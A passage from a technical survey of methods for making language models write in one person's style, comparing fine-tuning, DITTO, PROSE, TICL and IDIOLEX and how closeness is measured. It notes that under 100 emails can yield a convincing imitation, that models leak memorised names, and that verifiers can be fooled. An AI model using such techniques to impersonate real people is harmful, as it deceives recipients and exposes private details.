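If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B contain 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 weights each, so training adjusts 131,072 weights, 1/128 as many as W contains. A reduces the 4,096 inputs to 16 numbers, and B maps those to the 4,096 outputs. The adapter can therefore change the output in only 16 independent directions. Chakravorty hypothesizes that this is enough to capture a person's recurring preferences in wording and sentence structure, because the original model can already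 write.

In training on pairs, the loss usually counts only the person's own words. For an input x and a person's text y, it is

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the token at position t. The model reads the input but gets no reward for predicting it. This matters most when the input is a paraphrase, because otherwise the adapter would also learn to produce the machine prose that it is supposed to remove.

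An adapter is small enough to store separately for each person, while everyone shares the original model. The main alternative is retrieval, which finds relevant texts the person has already written and adds them to the prompt. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) compared the two methods on 50 prolific writers of online fiction and concluded that only adapters pick up style.

### Rewriting one scientist's prose

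*Small Is Enough* shows what this procedure can achieve on a laptop. Chakravorty began with about 36 papers that the scientist wrote or co-wrote between 2012 and 2025. Software extracted the text, removed citation markers, captions and page headers, and discarded passages full of tables or mathematics, leaving 487 paragraphs.

Three small models from different families each paraphrased every paragraph, so that the adapters would not learn to undo only one model's habits. The software then made the wording of about half the paraphrases more stereotypically machine-like, for example by changing "use" to "utilize". It also added small errors to about 30% of them. This produced 1,461 pairs.

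Chakravorty held out 73 paragraphs for testing, along with all three paraphrases of each. Splitting the pairs at random could have put one paraphrase of a paragraph in the training set and another in the test set, with the same correct answer. The study trained rank-8 adapters for four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights. Training took about 10 minutes for the smallest model and 68 for the largest.

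The main score runs from 0 to 1 and combines five measures:

| Measure | Share of the score |
|---|---|
| Probability that the scientist wrote the text, according to a classifier | 40% |
| Similarity in meaning to the paraphrase | 25% |
| Similarity to the scientist's original paragraph | 15% |
| Removal of typical AI words and phrases | 15% |
| Movement towards the scientist's average sentence length, punctuation and so on | 5% |

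All four models scored between 0.689 and 0.695, which is the basis for the title. But a model that returned the paraphrase unchanged would get full marks for preserving meaning and, because of how the study rescales the measures, half marks for removing AI phrases and for moving towards the scientist's averages. Those three measures would give it a score of 0.35 before counting the other two.

The classifier, which had been trained to separate the scientist's paragraphs from machine paraphrases, gave the rewrites an average probability of 0.51 to 0.53 of being the scientist's, so it could hardly tell which group they belonged to. Even a high score might have meant only that the rewrites looked human. The last measure barely changed, but it could have shown little besides differences in paragraph length, because it combined lengths of around 290 words with punctuation rates below 0.1 without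 putting them on a common scale. Delta avoids this problem by using z-scores.

There is stronger evidence that the rewrites looked less machine-made. The adapters removed roughly half of the listed AI phrases. Five chatbots rated paragraphs on a scale from 0 (human) to 10 (AI), and their average ratings were 3.5 for the originals, 5.3 for the rewrites and 6.9 for the paraphrases. Chakravorty therefore claims more success at making AI-edited prose natural than at recovering a personal style. Even the improvement in naturalness may not depend on the scientist's writing, because the study did not test an untrained model or one with samples in its prompt.

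Whether small models are enough also depends on the measure. The chatbots' average rating fell from 6.2 for the smallest model's rewrites to 4.5 for the largest model's. In one demonstration, the smallest model changed "utilized" to "used" but kept "Furthermore" and "In essence" and dropped the last two sentences. The largest model removed those phrases and kept most of the content. Three passes over the data may have been too many for the larger models. The largest model's error on paragraphs held back from training rose from 1.33 after the first pass to 1.43 after the third, while the smallest model's stayed at 1.66.

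Chakrabarty and colleagues got much stronger results on style. They asked 28 readers from creative-writing programmes to compare the models' excerpts with imitations by writers from the same programmes. The readers strongly preferred the human imitations when GPT-4o and two other chatbots had only a prompt with samples. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on everything an author had published, the readers had an estimated 74% chance of choosing its excerpt as truer to the author's style, though the human writers had only 20 excerpts to work from. The median cost was $81 per author.

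The training pairs may explain part of the difference between the two studies. A paraphrase already contains complete sentences, so a model can eliminate much of its error by keeping most of them. The model has to supply more of the wording when it starts from a description of a scene, so reducing its error depends more on learning how the author writes. But the studies also used different models, genres and amounts of text, so this explanation needs a direct test.

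### How much writing it takes

In 2021 Jan Hendrik Kirchner made #IAN, an early hobby example of this approach, by training the open base model GPT-J on about 50 megabytes of his emails, chats and notes. *Making of #IAN* describes the model as good for ideas but bad at answering questions. When asked for the capital of Spain, it produced a list of further questions.

Liu, Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Customizing Large Language Model Generation Style using Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, ran a more systematic test on ten authors, from Samuel Richardson to George Orwell. They trained an adapter for Llama 2 on each author's books, as plain text without pairs. A classifier attributed 88% of the resulting passages to the right author, compared with 69% when the same model had five excerpts in its prompt and 26% when a chat version had only the author's name and an instruction. Llama 2's original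 training probably included most of these books, so an unknown writer would be a harder test.

Plain text contains no requests, so these models were poor at following instructions. Liu and colleagues therefore added a second adapter, trained on general instructions, making the matrix W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ (scaling factors omitted). On creative-writing requests, the combined model for Virginia Woolf scored 0.70 for similarity to her style, compared with 0.57 for the instruction adapter alone.

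The results suggest that an adapter needs a lot of text. The classifier's accuracy was 88% with 80,000 tokens of training text, 81% with 56,000, 44% with 28,000, and 11% with 4,000, which is about what guessing among ten authors would give.

The Panza experiments needed far less text. Models trained on 25 emails reached about 90% of the word overlap with real emails that training on the full archive gave, and 75 to 100 emails gave about the same overlap as the full archive, although a measure of style took longer to level off. The researchers also showed emails to people who knew the supposed sender, and they were suspicious of 6 out of 25 genuine emails, 8 out of 25 from models trained on 75 emails, and 16 out of 25 from Llama 3 without this training. The samples are small, but the 2025 version of the paper, *Cheap and Effective Personalization of Foundation Language Models*, concludes that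 fewer than 100 emails are enough for a convincing imitation, which also makes impersonation easier.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues made three passes over the text regardless of its length. With 4,000 tokens split into pieces of 256, and at least four pieces per update, their model was updated about a dozen times at most. Nicolicioiu and colleagues made 11 passes over their sets of 25 emails, which gave about three times as many updates, and used a step size twice as large. They also started with a model that could already write an email on request. The poor result with 4,000 tokens may therefore be due as much to too little training as to too little text.

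### Checking for copied content

A model can also resemble a writer by repeating names and facts from the writer's text. Liu and colleagues tested this with prompts that would naturally continue with a name, such as "I don't believe this, said". Half of the names the P. G. Wodehouse model produced, including Bingo and Aunt Agatha, came from its training text. Similarly, a model trained on Maya's writing might mention Priya or another client's fee in a draft to Tom.

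The researchers then left names out of the loss, so names stayed in the input but the model was not trained to predict them. The share of names from the training text fell from 50% to 23% for Wodehouse and from 61% to 45% for Jane Austen. Using those two authors as examples, the researchers concluded that leaving names out had little effect on style.

The results for Orwell are less reassuring. The classifier's accuracy on his model fell from 98% to 16%, although the model's vocabulary, sentence structure and punctuation stayed about as close to his as before. The classifier had probably been recognising the names of Orwell's characters. If so, some of the 88% accuracy in the main test may also have come from memorised names.

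A fine-tuned model can reproduce names that appeared only in its training inputs. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained models to write follow-up plans from German hospital records. They gave each model the text before a name and the name's first letter. A small Llama model completed 25 names correctly before training and 91 after, though both counts were repeats of only 15 different names. For a larger Llama model, the count fell from 83 to 48. How often a name appeared in the records explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the small model produced it, so removing only the most common names would not be enough. Maya would need to replace names in the generated requests as well as in her emails.

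LoRA reduces the risk of copying whole passages. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found almost no such copying in GPT-2 and Llama 3 models trained with LoRA, and much more when training changed all the weights. But Liu and colleagues' Wodehouse model repeated names even though it used LoRA, so a developer should search for repeated names as well as long copied passages, since a search for passages alone could miss them. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on one author can make a model reproduce text from published books it memorised in its original training, so the search should also extend beyond the user's samples.

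### When the writer changes

Bloch limited an idiolect to one period of a person's life, but training archives often cover many years. The papers in *Small Is Enough* span 13 years. Suppose Maya accepted rush jobs until last spring and has refused them since. In most of her archive she accepts them, so a model trained on it to answer clients would probably accept them too. The replies would sound like Maya, so Tom would have no reason to doubt them.

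A random test sample would mostly contain old emails and could miss the change. Maya could instead leave her most recent emails and some older ones out of training, then compare the model's error on the two sets. A much higher error on the recent emails would suggest that her style, work or views had changed.

She could then retrain the model, but *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) lists retraining for every new batch of text among the reasons that one model per author is impractical at scale. *Guardian Angels* proposes dynamic evaluation, which would instead update the weights continually.

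Another option is to keep changeable facts out of the weights. Kirchner eventually did this. *Making of IAN v2* (2025) describes the replacement for #IAN as Claude with a custom prompt and access to his notes, which he can correct without retraining a model.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues combined an adapter for style with retrieved emails for facts. At first, retrieval made the drafts less accurate, apparently because the model reused too much of the old emails. They then added retrieved emails to the training examples so the model could learn to ignore irrelevant ones.

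## Training on preferences or descriptions drawn from a person's writing

Fine-tuning on Maya's emails makes her wording more likely, but it does not show the model what she would not write. Preference optimisation addresses this by pairing her text with text she would like less. Fine-tuning also stores what the model has learned about her as numbers, which she cannot interpret. Written descriptions put her style into words she can check.

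### Ranking the user's text above the model's

In preference optimisation, each training example consists of a request and two answers, one preferred and one rejected. The standard method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. As *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* explains, DPO needs no separate model to score the answers, because the loss itself compares them:

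L = −log σ(β(r₊ − r₋))

The term r₊ is the logarithm of the ratio of the preferred answer's probability under the current model to its probability under a frozen reference copy. The term r₋ is the same quantity for the rejected answer. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how much a change from the reference copy counts.

Suppose the preferred answer is "hi tom. right, so friday won't work. weds as agreed?" and the rejected one begins "Hi Tom, I hope this message finds you well." Suppose also that training has made the first about seven times as likely as it was, a log-ratio of +2, and the second about a twentieth as likely, a log-ratio of −3. With β at 0.1, the number inside σ is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.622, the loss is about 0.47, down from 0.69 before training, when both log-ratios were 0.

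The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios, so values of −1 and −6 would also give a loss of 0.47, although the model would then be less likely to write Maya's email than when it started. *DTO* (2026) describes a variant that needs less computation because it drops the reference copy. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* tried several variants on product reviews and found none that consistently beat standard DPO.

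The obvious way to get pairs is to ask Maya to choose between drafts, but this kind of training normally uses thousands of choices. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, found a way to avoid asking. Their method, DITTO, which they first released in 2024, assumes that whatever the user wrote is better than whatever the model writes. For Maya, the first round would go like this:

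1. Maya supplies seven emails, each with the request it fulfils. A few steps of ordinary fine-tuning bring the model roughly into line with them.
2. The model writes ten attempts at each request, making 70 in all.
3. Software pairs each attempt with Maya's real email and marks hers as preferred. Nobody has to read the attempts.
4. DPO trains the model on the 70 pairs, and the improved model writes a new set of attempts for the next round.

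In later rounds, about 70% of the pairs rank Maya's emails above the model's newest attempts, and 20% rank them above older ones. The rest rank newer attempts above older ones, on the assumption that the model has been improving. DITTO's win rate in one test fell from 70% to 57% when the researchers generated all the rejected text at the start instead of generating new attempts during training.

DITTO is in the same family of methods as DAgger, but Maya does not have to do the labelling that makes DAgger impractical, because her original email already serves as the right answer to each request. However, DITTO treats every attempt by the model as a failure, even one she would gladly have sent. It also treats all the emails she supplies as ideal, including any she regretted.

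#### What people preferred

Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on Mistral 7B, a small open model, using a LoRA adapter. Sixteen people, many of them PhD students, each wrote four emails for training. They then compared emails generated with different methods for two new tasks, without knowing which method had produced each email.

| Method | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same emails | 55.5% |
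| GPT-4 with the emails in its prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the participant wrote and refined | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with only the task | 27.3% |

A larger test used the writing of ten students and ten journalists, with GPT-4 as the judge. Across this study and that test, DITTO outperformed the other methods by an average of 19 percentage points.

The participants chose the email they preferred, which may not be the one that sounded most like them. They could also start their training emails from a GPT-4 draft, and typically changed a little under half of it. People in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* left many machine-like traits in place when they edited drafts, so DITTO may have learned some of GPT-4's style from these emails.

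One of the researchers also compared the two kinds of feedback directly by labelling 500 pairs of drafts. When the drafts came from the unmodified model, training on all 500 choices did not improve it. When they came from a model already fine-tuned on the researcher's emails, training on 500 choices still gave worse results than DITTO did with four emails. This is only one person's experience, but the likely reason applies generally. If both drafts sound like a chatbot, the choice between them contains very little information about how Maya writes.

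DITTO has a similar weakness, since all its rejected text comes from a model. A model trained this way could get many of the comparisons right by learning to sound human, without learning to sound like Maya. Using other people's writing as the rejected text should force it to learn finer distinctions. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection* tested this on Amazon book reviews, scoring the output by its word overlap with the user's real review. DPO scored higher with other users' reviews as the rejected text than with machine-written ones (0.152 against 0.135 on one measure, and 0.323 against 0.314 on another). A second method gave mixed results. Training an adapter on each user's own reviews, with no rejected text, scored 0.178 and 0.290 on the same measures, so it is not clear that the pairs were worth using.

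DITTO took 15 minutes to train on seven samples, compared with two minutes for ordinary fine-tuning. It also made the model lose other skills. The model would even refuse to write a program, replying that it had no idea how to code. Switching the adapter off for such requests solved this.

### When a description is true but useless

A chatbot can be asked to describe a writer's style and then to write in it. *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*, by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, describes how his brother tried this to have Claude write some of his work emails. His brother uploaded examples to Claude's style feature, which summarized them as "clear, concise, professional language". The emails Claude then wrote sounded like Spock, the logical officer from *Star Trek*.

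The summary came with sample emails, but Claude had condensed them. In the originals, the brother weighs options and says how uncertain he is, while Claude's versions contain only assertions. Claude had in effect told itself to imitate an AI summary of him. A commenter had the same trouble and now writes style prompts by hand.

Demski suggests a test for such descriptions, which he calls invertibility. If a model can go from a text to a description of its style, then going back from the description should make the original text more probable. For a request x, an email y and a description s, the improvement is

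log p(y | x, s) − log p(y | x)

In an earlier example, a general model gave the full stop after "hi tom" a probability of 0.05. The description "Clear, concise and professional" might lower that to 0.04, a change of −0.22 in natural log probability. "Writes in lower case and puts a full stop after the greeting" might raise it to 0.6, a gain of 2.48. Adding up these changes over a whole email shows whether the description helps.

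A description could score well just by quoting the email, so the test should use emails that the model did not see when it wrote the description. It should also include other people's emails for comparison. If "friendly" raises the probability of Priya's emails as much as Maya's, it doesn't identify anything distinctive about Maya.

A description that passes the test works as a prompt but, as Demski acknowledges, may not be accurate. He would also like models to respond the same way to descriptions that mean the same thing, which would be further evidence that they respond to the content and not to quirks of phrasing. He proposes training models to have both properties but reports no experiments.

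Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, trained a system with nearly the same goal. They started with software that converts a text's style into a list of numbers, and wanted to find an instruction that would lead a chatbot to write text with similar numbers. Because they couldn't search every possible instruction, they assembled 1,010 style instructions, such as "Use short, punchy words", and had three models write 1.8 million answers following various combinations. They then trained a decoder to recover the instructions from an answer's numbers. When the targets were human-written texts, the decoder's instructions brought a chatbot's style 26% closer to the target than the usual approach of prompting with the text itself. But a set of general instructions is unlikely to include anything as specific as opening bad news with "right, so".

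*POPI* (2025) also trains the step that produces the description. In one example, the untrained summary listed the qualities of any well-written review, while the trained one identified the user's preference for positive reviews. This is useful, but it concerns the user's judgement more than their style.

### Inferring a description and checking it

Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, present PROSE, a method for refining a description of a user's preferences. It starts from a request the user has already answered. The model uses the description to write its own answer, compares it with the user's, and revises the description to reduce the difference. It does this up to five times.

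Suppose the model's first email to Tom spends three sentences apologising. The model might add "do not apologise" and "write in lower case" to its description of Maya, try again, and then add "mention Wednesday". Next, PROSE splits the description into separate preferences and scores each one against Maya's other relevant emails, from −2 if an email clearly contradicts the preference to +2 if it clearly confirms it. PROSE drops preferences with a low average score, which should remove "mention Wednesday".

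The researchers tested PROSE on simulated users. For each user, they had GPT-4o write five samples that followed a short list of preferences, such as writing like a tweet or being sharply critical. Other models then tried to write as that user would, without seeing the list. The scores below run from −2 to 2 and measure how well the output followed the list.

| What the model had to work with | Average score |
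|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | −1.00 |
| A description from CIPHER, an earlier method | 0.14 |
| A description from PROSE | 1.07 |
| The user's samples | 1.37 |
| The samples and PROSE's description | 1.49 |
| The hidden list itself | 1.83 |

Most of PROSE's improvement came from the repeated attempts, and the checking step added less than two percentage points. On average the samples alone beat the description alone. Samples were better at conveying a format, such as a tweet, but descriptions were better at conveying a tone. Sixteen people compared outputs for some of the same simulated users and preferred the combination of samples and description to samples alone 69% of the time.

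The test also showed the sensitivity to phrasing that Demski wants to remove. Sorting the preferences by length, instead of leaving them in the model's own order, cut performance by 11%.

A bigger problem is that the simulated users wrote from a short list and Maya doesn't, so there may be no list for PROSE to find. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) gives more reason for caution, though it tested simpler methods of the same kind rather than PROSE itself. In the study, people and GPT-4o each edited article summaries to suit a particular audience. For an audience of children, people cut the summaries to 88 tokens on average, while GPT-4o's versions averaged 157. Putting past edits in the prompt helped after a single round with simulated users, but brought no significant improvement over ten rounds with people.

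Written preferences seemed to help the people who used them, but only eight people did, and they appeared to be just deleting sentences. In one case the model correctly noted that "the user shortened the summary significantly", but it did not record how long the summaries had been, so the later ones were no shorter. Like the description of Demski's brother as clear and concise, this note was true but did not help the model write.

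#### Hypotheses about the user

*HyPerAlign* (Gârbacea and Tan, 2025) treats each statement about a user as a hypothesis. An existing program, HypoGenic, prompts a language model to propose hypotheses from the user's samples, scores them on those samples, and refines those that score well while still considering less-tested ones. Up to ten of the best hypotheses go into the prompt of whichever model does the writing.

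These hypotheses cover opinions as well as style. For one student, they included opposition to legalising drugs and a preference for arguing from cause and effect. A model that followed the list would therefore argue for the student's views as well as imitate the student's way of arguing. A similar list for Maya might include that she holds clients to agreed dates, and she could cross that out if it were wrong.

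HyPerAlign beat DITTO in about 67% of comparisons when both used Mistral 7B. When HyPerAlign used GPT-4, it won 97% on emails and essays but only 55% on news articles, where writers reveal less of themselves. However, the judge was another language model that was given the same hypotheses used in HyPerAlign's prompt, which would have favoured text that displayed the listed traits as conspicuously as possible. Gârbacea and Tan recognise this problem and also ran comparisons in which the judge saw the author's samples instead.

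In one of Gârbacea and Tan's own examples, the model's imitation of a user reads like a parody. The user's samples included a short, silly email about a laboratory ice cream social, which ended "Be there or be a melted ice cream cone!" Asked for a Thanksgiving invitation, the model wrote a much longer email with autumn leaves that "dance their way down", a hope that the message found everyone in good health, and the line about the ice cream cone. Gârbacea and Tan prefer this email to DITTO's plainer invitation.

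Their paper also reports improvements of up to 70% in "deliberative alignment", a term borrowed from a method that trains models to reason about safety rules before they answer. This experiment used no personal writing. HypoGenic used a set of harmless and harmful prompts to learn hypotheses about when a request is safe to answer. Some of the harmless prompts only sound dangerous, such as "How to kill the lights?" Models were then tested with these hypotheses in their prompts on two collections of forbidden requests. Refusals scored 0, and other answers scored up to 1 depending on how specific and convincing they were. On one collection, a small DeepSeek model's average score fell from 0.567 to 0.167, which is the 70% improvement.

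The result shows that the model gave less harmful answers to forbidden requests. It cannot support the paper's claim that the model also became more helpful, because a model that refused everything would have got a perfect score. It also does not show that matching a user's style or personality makes a model safer.

#### Learning from explained mistakes

Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, adapted DITTO's idea for models that users can prompt but not train. Their method, TICL, puts some of the user's samples in the prompt and asks the model to fulfil a request the user has already answered. The model then compares its attempt with the user's text and explains how the styles differ. TICL adds the attempt and the explanation to the prompt as an example of what to avoid, unless the model judges the attempt a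 good match. It goes through the samples four times and keeps the version of the prompt that does best on two held-out texts.

A prompt for Maya might include a failed attempt that began "Additionally, I wanted to let you know", with an explanation that she never uses formal connecting words and gets to the point in her first sentence. With Claude 3 Sonnet, a judging model preferred TICL's output to the author's own text 54.5% of the time on student emails and essays. Removing the explanations lowered this to 46%, and removing the failed attempts as well lowered it to 43.5%. A rival method, which searched for the best general instruction, never beat the author's own text. It produced sensible advice, such as using rhetorical devices and simple sentences, but this did not make the text sound like anyone in particular.

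These results make TICL look somewhat better than it is, since the researchers chose the writers whom the judge could identify most reliably. They are also hard to reconcile with Sawant's study, in which prompting with samples barely helped, as measured by an authorship program. The two studies used different writers and models, and may also have measured different things.

TICL won 77% of its comparisons with DITTO on average, but it ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, while DITTO ran on the much smaller Mistral 7B. On emails and essays, Claude beat DITTO 74% of the time with only the samples in its prompt, and TICL raised that to 79.5%, so most of the advantage on those tasks came from the larger model. When Cho and colleagues tried TICL on Mistral 7B, it worked poorly because the model kept imitating the examples marked as bad. The finished prompts also did not transfer between models.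 GPT-4o did worse with the prompt Claude had built than with plain samples.

#### A description as a checklist

All these models are old, and better ones might need less help. Patel, Kini and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*, tested three newer models on nearly 9,000 abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts. Each model filled in a profile of the user under 28 headings, from hedging to paragraph length, quoting the user as evidence and listing habits to avoid. The model then wrote a draft from four of the user's samples and revised it twice against the profile.

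Giving the model both a profile of the user's writing and samples of it beat the standard method, which adds only relevant samples to the prompt, in 25 of 27 comparisons of word overlap with the user's real text. Using the profile without the samples was worse than using both in all 27. A single prompt came close to the full method at much lower cost by telling the model to study the samples silently, write a draft and check it. The profile was most useful for correcting layout.

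The profiles captured real habits. One predicted sentences of 24 words for an abstract whose sentences averaged 25.5. It also described the author as avoiding the first person, but the abstract included "we propose" and "we derive". Four samples may not be enough to distinguish a rule from a coincidence. A user who can read the profile can correct that kind of mistake, but a habit the profile has missed is harder to notice.

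### Turning a measure of idiolect into a training objective

A model can also learn from a numerical measure of style, without any rejected text or description. Kantharuban and colleagues built one such measure, IDIOLEX, from Reddit comments in regional communities. They gave two sentences a proximity score of 3 if they came from the same comment, 2 if they only shared an author, 1 if they only shared a dialect community, and 0 if they came from different communities. They assumed that pairs with higher scores are usually more alike in style.

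The software represents each sentence as a list of numbers and learns to give closer pairs more similar lists. For a sentence compared with two others, i and j, the loss is

max(0, λ − (rᵢ − rⱼ)(sᵢ − sⱼ))

where r is the proximity score, s is the similarity between the lists, and λ is a margin that rises to 0.5 during training. Suppose i is by the same author, with a score of 2, and j is by a neighbour, with a score of 1. If the similarities are 0.6 and 0.5, the loss is 0.5 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.4. If they are 0.8 and 0.2, the gap exceeds the margin and the loss is 0.

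In a second stage, IDIOLEX also learns to predict features of grammar and vocabulary that GPT-5 mini marked in some of the sentences. The features come from textbooks on Spanish and Arabic dialects, so this stage shifts the measure towards what groups share rather than what is peculiar to one person.

The Spanish tests all measured recognition. IDIOLEX did slightly better than the winning entry in a dialect identification competition. It also attributed single sentences to the right author 38% of the time, compared with 28% for the best alternative. Its scores were nearly unrelated to meaning, with a correlation of 0.09 between similarity of style and similarity of content.

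Only the Arabic tests used the measure to train a language model. Kantharuban and colleagues added a second term to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

L = L_text + 0.5(1 − cos(g(h), e))

Here e is the list of numbers that IDIOLEX assigns to the correct response, h is the language model's average internal state over that response, and g is a learned conversion between the two. The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, so the extra term is zero when the model's internal state fully reflects the style.

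Two models were trained on about 50,000 examples. With the extra term, Llama 3.1 scored higher for dialect in all five varieties of Arabic (from 0.57 to 0.60 in Moroccan, for example), and its translations improved. Allam, a model built for Arabic and English, scored higher in Moroccan, Egyptian and Palestinian Arabic, the same in Saudi, and slightly lower in Syrian, where it fell from 0.13 to 0.12.

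The gains in matching a community's dialect are modest, and nobody has yet shown that the method can match one person's idiolect. The extra term also rewards a model for representing the style of a correct response internally, so the model might learn to recognise a style without getting much better at producing it.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Writing used in the tests | Cost | Can the user read the result? | How to correct it |
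|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 4–7 samples | About 15 minutes of training | No | Change the samples and retrain |
| PROSE and HyPerAlign | 4–7 samples | Many model calls to write the description, then a short prompt | Yes | Edit a line |
| TICL | 7 samples, plus 2 for choosing the prompt | Up to 28 attempts in advance, then a long prompt for every request | Yes, but it is long | Remove an example or rewrite an explanation |
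| IDIOLEX objective | Many people's comments, then about 50,000 training examples | Training the measure and then the model | No | Change the data and retrain |

If Maya wants a small model that runs on her own computer and has only a few emails, DITTO is the best supported of these choices. If she uses a large model she cannot train, she should give it real samples of her writing and add either a description or some mistakes with explanations. A description alone makes sense mainly when prompts have to be short, since PROSE's descriptions used about a tenth as many tokens as the samples. The IDIOLEX objective suits a developer who wants to serve a whole dialect community.

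For a user with hundreds of emails, ordinary fine-tuning may still be the best option. The tests in which DITTO outperformed it used at most seven samples, and Patel and colleagues did not compare their method with fine-tuning.

Descriptions are the easiest to correct, but editing the description may not be enough. Suppose Maya's profile says that she accepts rush jobs, which she stopped doing last spring. She can change that line in a few seconds. But if the prompt also includes old emails in which she agrees to rush jobs, the model may follow those instead, so she would need to remove them too.

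## Measuring how close the match is

The studies of prompting described earlier disagree partly because they used different measures. Sawant scored the same 1,000 imitations with an authorship program, a judging model and a comparison of function words. The three sets of scores were almost unrelated, with no correlation above 0.07. A method can therefore appear to succeed or fail depending on which measure its developer reports.

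### Loss on held-out text

The cheapest measure does not require the model to write anything. It is the average loss, −log p per token, on writing by the person that was not used in training. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the average loss on Maya's held-out emails from 3.2 to 2.9 nats per token, a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity:

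e^3.2 ≈ 24.5

e^2.9 ≈ 18.2

Before training, the model's average uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among 24.5 equally likely tokens. Training reduced that number to about 18. A typical token in Maya's writing became about 35% more probable, since e^0.3 is about 1.35.

Part of the fall in loss may come from text that has little to do with her idiolect, such as her signature block. If the signature makes up a tenth of the tokens and its loss falls by 3 nats, the average loss falls by 0.3 nats even if the model has learned nothing else.

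One way to check the match is to test the model on other people's writing too. Fine-tuning a model to match Maya should lower its loss much more on her emails than on Priya's. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a separate model on each author's work and tested every model on every author's held-out text. Each author's own model had the lowest loss on that author's text. The study also trained versions on function words alone and on content words alone, which helps to separate style from subject matter.

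Even if perplexity falls a lot, the model's drafts may not sound like Maya, because in this test the model predicts each token from her real words, whereas in a draft it continues from its own. Perplexities are comparable only between models that split text into tokens the same way.

### Authorship verification

A verification program takes two texts and estimates whether one person wrote both. LUAR, which several of these studies use, is a neural network trained on Reddit posts. It turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts by the same author should get similar lists. Whoever uses it then has to choose how similar two lists must be to count as a match.

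In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) set the limit using Amazon reviews by 2,144 people. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. A limit of 0.265 best separated the two groups. Gupta and Ishihara then gave six chatbots three reviews by each of the 100 reviewers with the most consistent styles, and asked each chatbot to imitate that reviewer in a review of a different kind of product.

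Gemini 3 Pro got within the limit 32.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did so 2.5% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%, while GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never did. But Gemini had copied from the samples. Its reviews contained about 700 sentences that matched them exactly, even when the prompt forbade copying. Two halves of the reviewers' own work had only 58 exact matches between them. In one case Gemini took a reviewer's complaint about persuading Fitbit to add a feature and replaced "fitbit" with "the developers". A verifier cannot distinguish this from skilled imitation, so a developer should always check for copying too.

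These models were current in January 2026, and their makers have since released stronger ones. The study also tested only prompting.

A low score can be misleading too, because a verifier may reject a text for looking machine-written even if the model has picked up some of the person's habits. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) used six verification methods to test GPT-4o's imitations of people's emails, text messages and tweets. The imitations failed to pass as the real authors' work. Some methods rejected them more reliably than they rejected genuine writing by other people, partly because GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary.

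This may be why Sawant's imitations scored so badly against real posts. When the authorship program compared the imitations only with one another, it could usually identify which ones had the same target, scoring 0.918 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The prompts had made the model's writing more like each target's, but not nearly enough to hide the model's own style.

Verification also needs plenty of text. On the same scale, the program scored 0.76 when it compared real blog posts one at a time and 0.96 when it compared them in groups of five. One of Maya's ten-word emails would give the program very little to compare, so she should test a batch.

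Simple counts of a writer's habits are easier to imitate than the patterns a full analysis examines. Zeng and Nini describe how Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too, but forensic linguists saw that he used them for a different grammatical function.

A determined developer can also fool the better programs. Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues in which attacks designed to deceive verification systems succeeded up to 78% of the time. If a developer trains a model to score well on one verifier, somebody should test the model with a different one.

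### Why the topic must stay the same

Each person tends to write about the same subjects, so a program can learn to recognise Maya by what she writes about. It might then score a chatbot's polished email about gouache and page proofs higher than a lower-case note Maya wrote about her dentist.

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) measured how large this effect can be. The researchers gave chatbots a neutral summary of a text by an ordinary person and asked them to write the text out again. In one condition the chatbots also saw five samples of that person's writing, and in the other they saw only the summary. A program trained on the writers' real texts then listed the five people most likely to have written each chatbot's version. The table shows how often the list included the original writer when the chatbot was GPT-4o.

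| Type of writing | Summary only | Summary and five samples | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 84% | 87% | 10% |
| Emails | 29% | 60% | 3% |
| Blogs | 17% | 39% | 5% |
| Online forums | 19% | 27% | 5% |

The 87% for news is weak evidence of mimicry, because GPT-4o scored 84% without seeing any of the journalist's writing. Wang and colleagues explain that journalists cover distinct subjects, which the summaries reveal. Writing samples helped much more with emails, raising the score by 31 points. So the paper's conclusion that chatbots imitate people better in news and email is well supported only for email.

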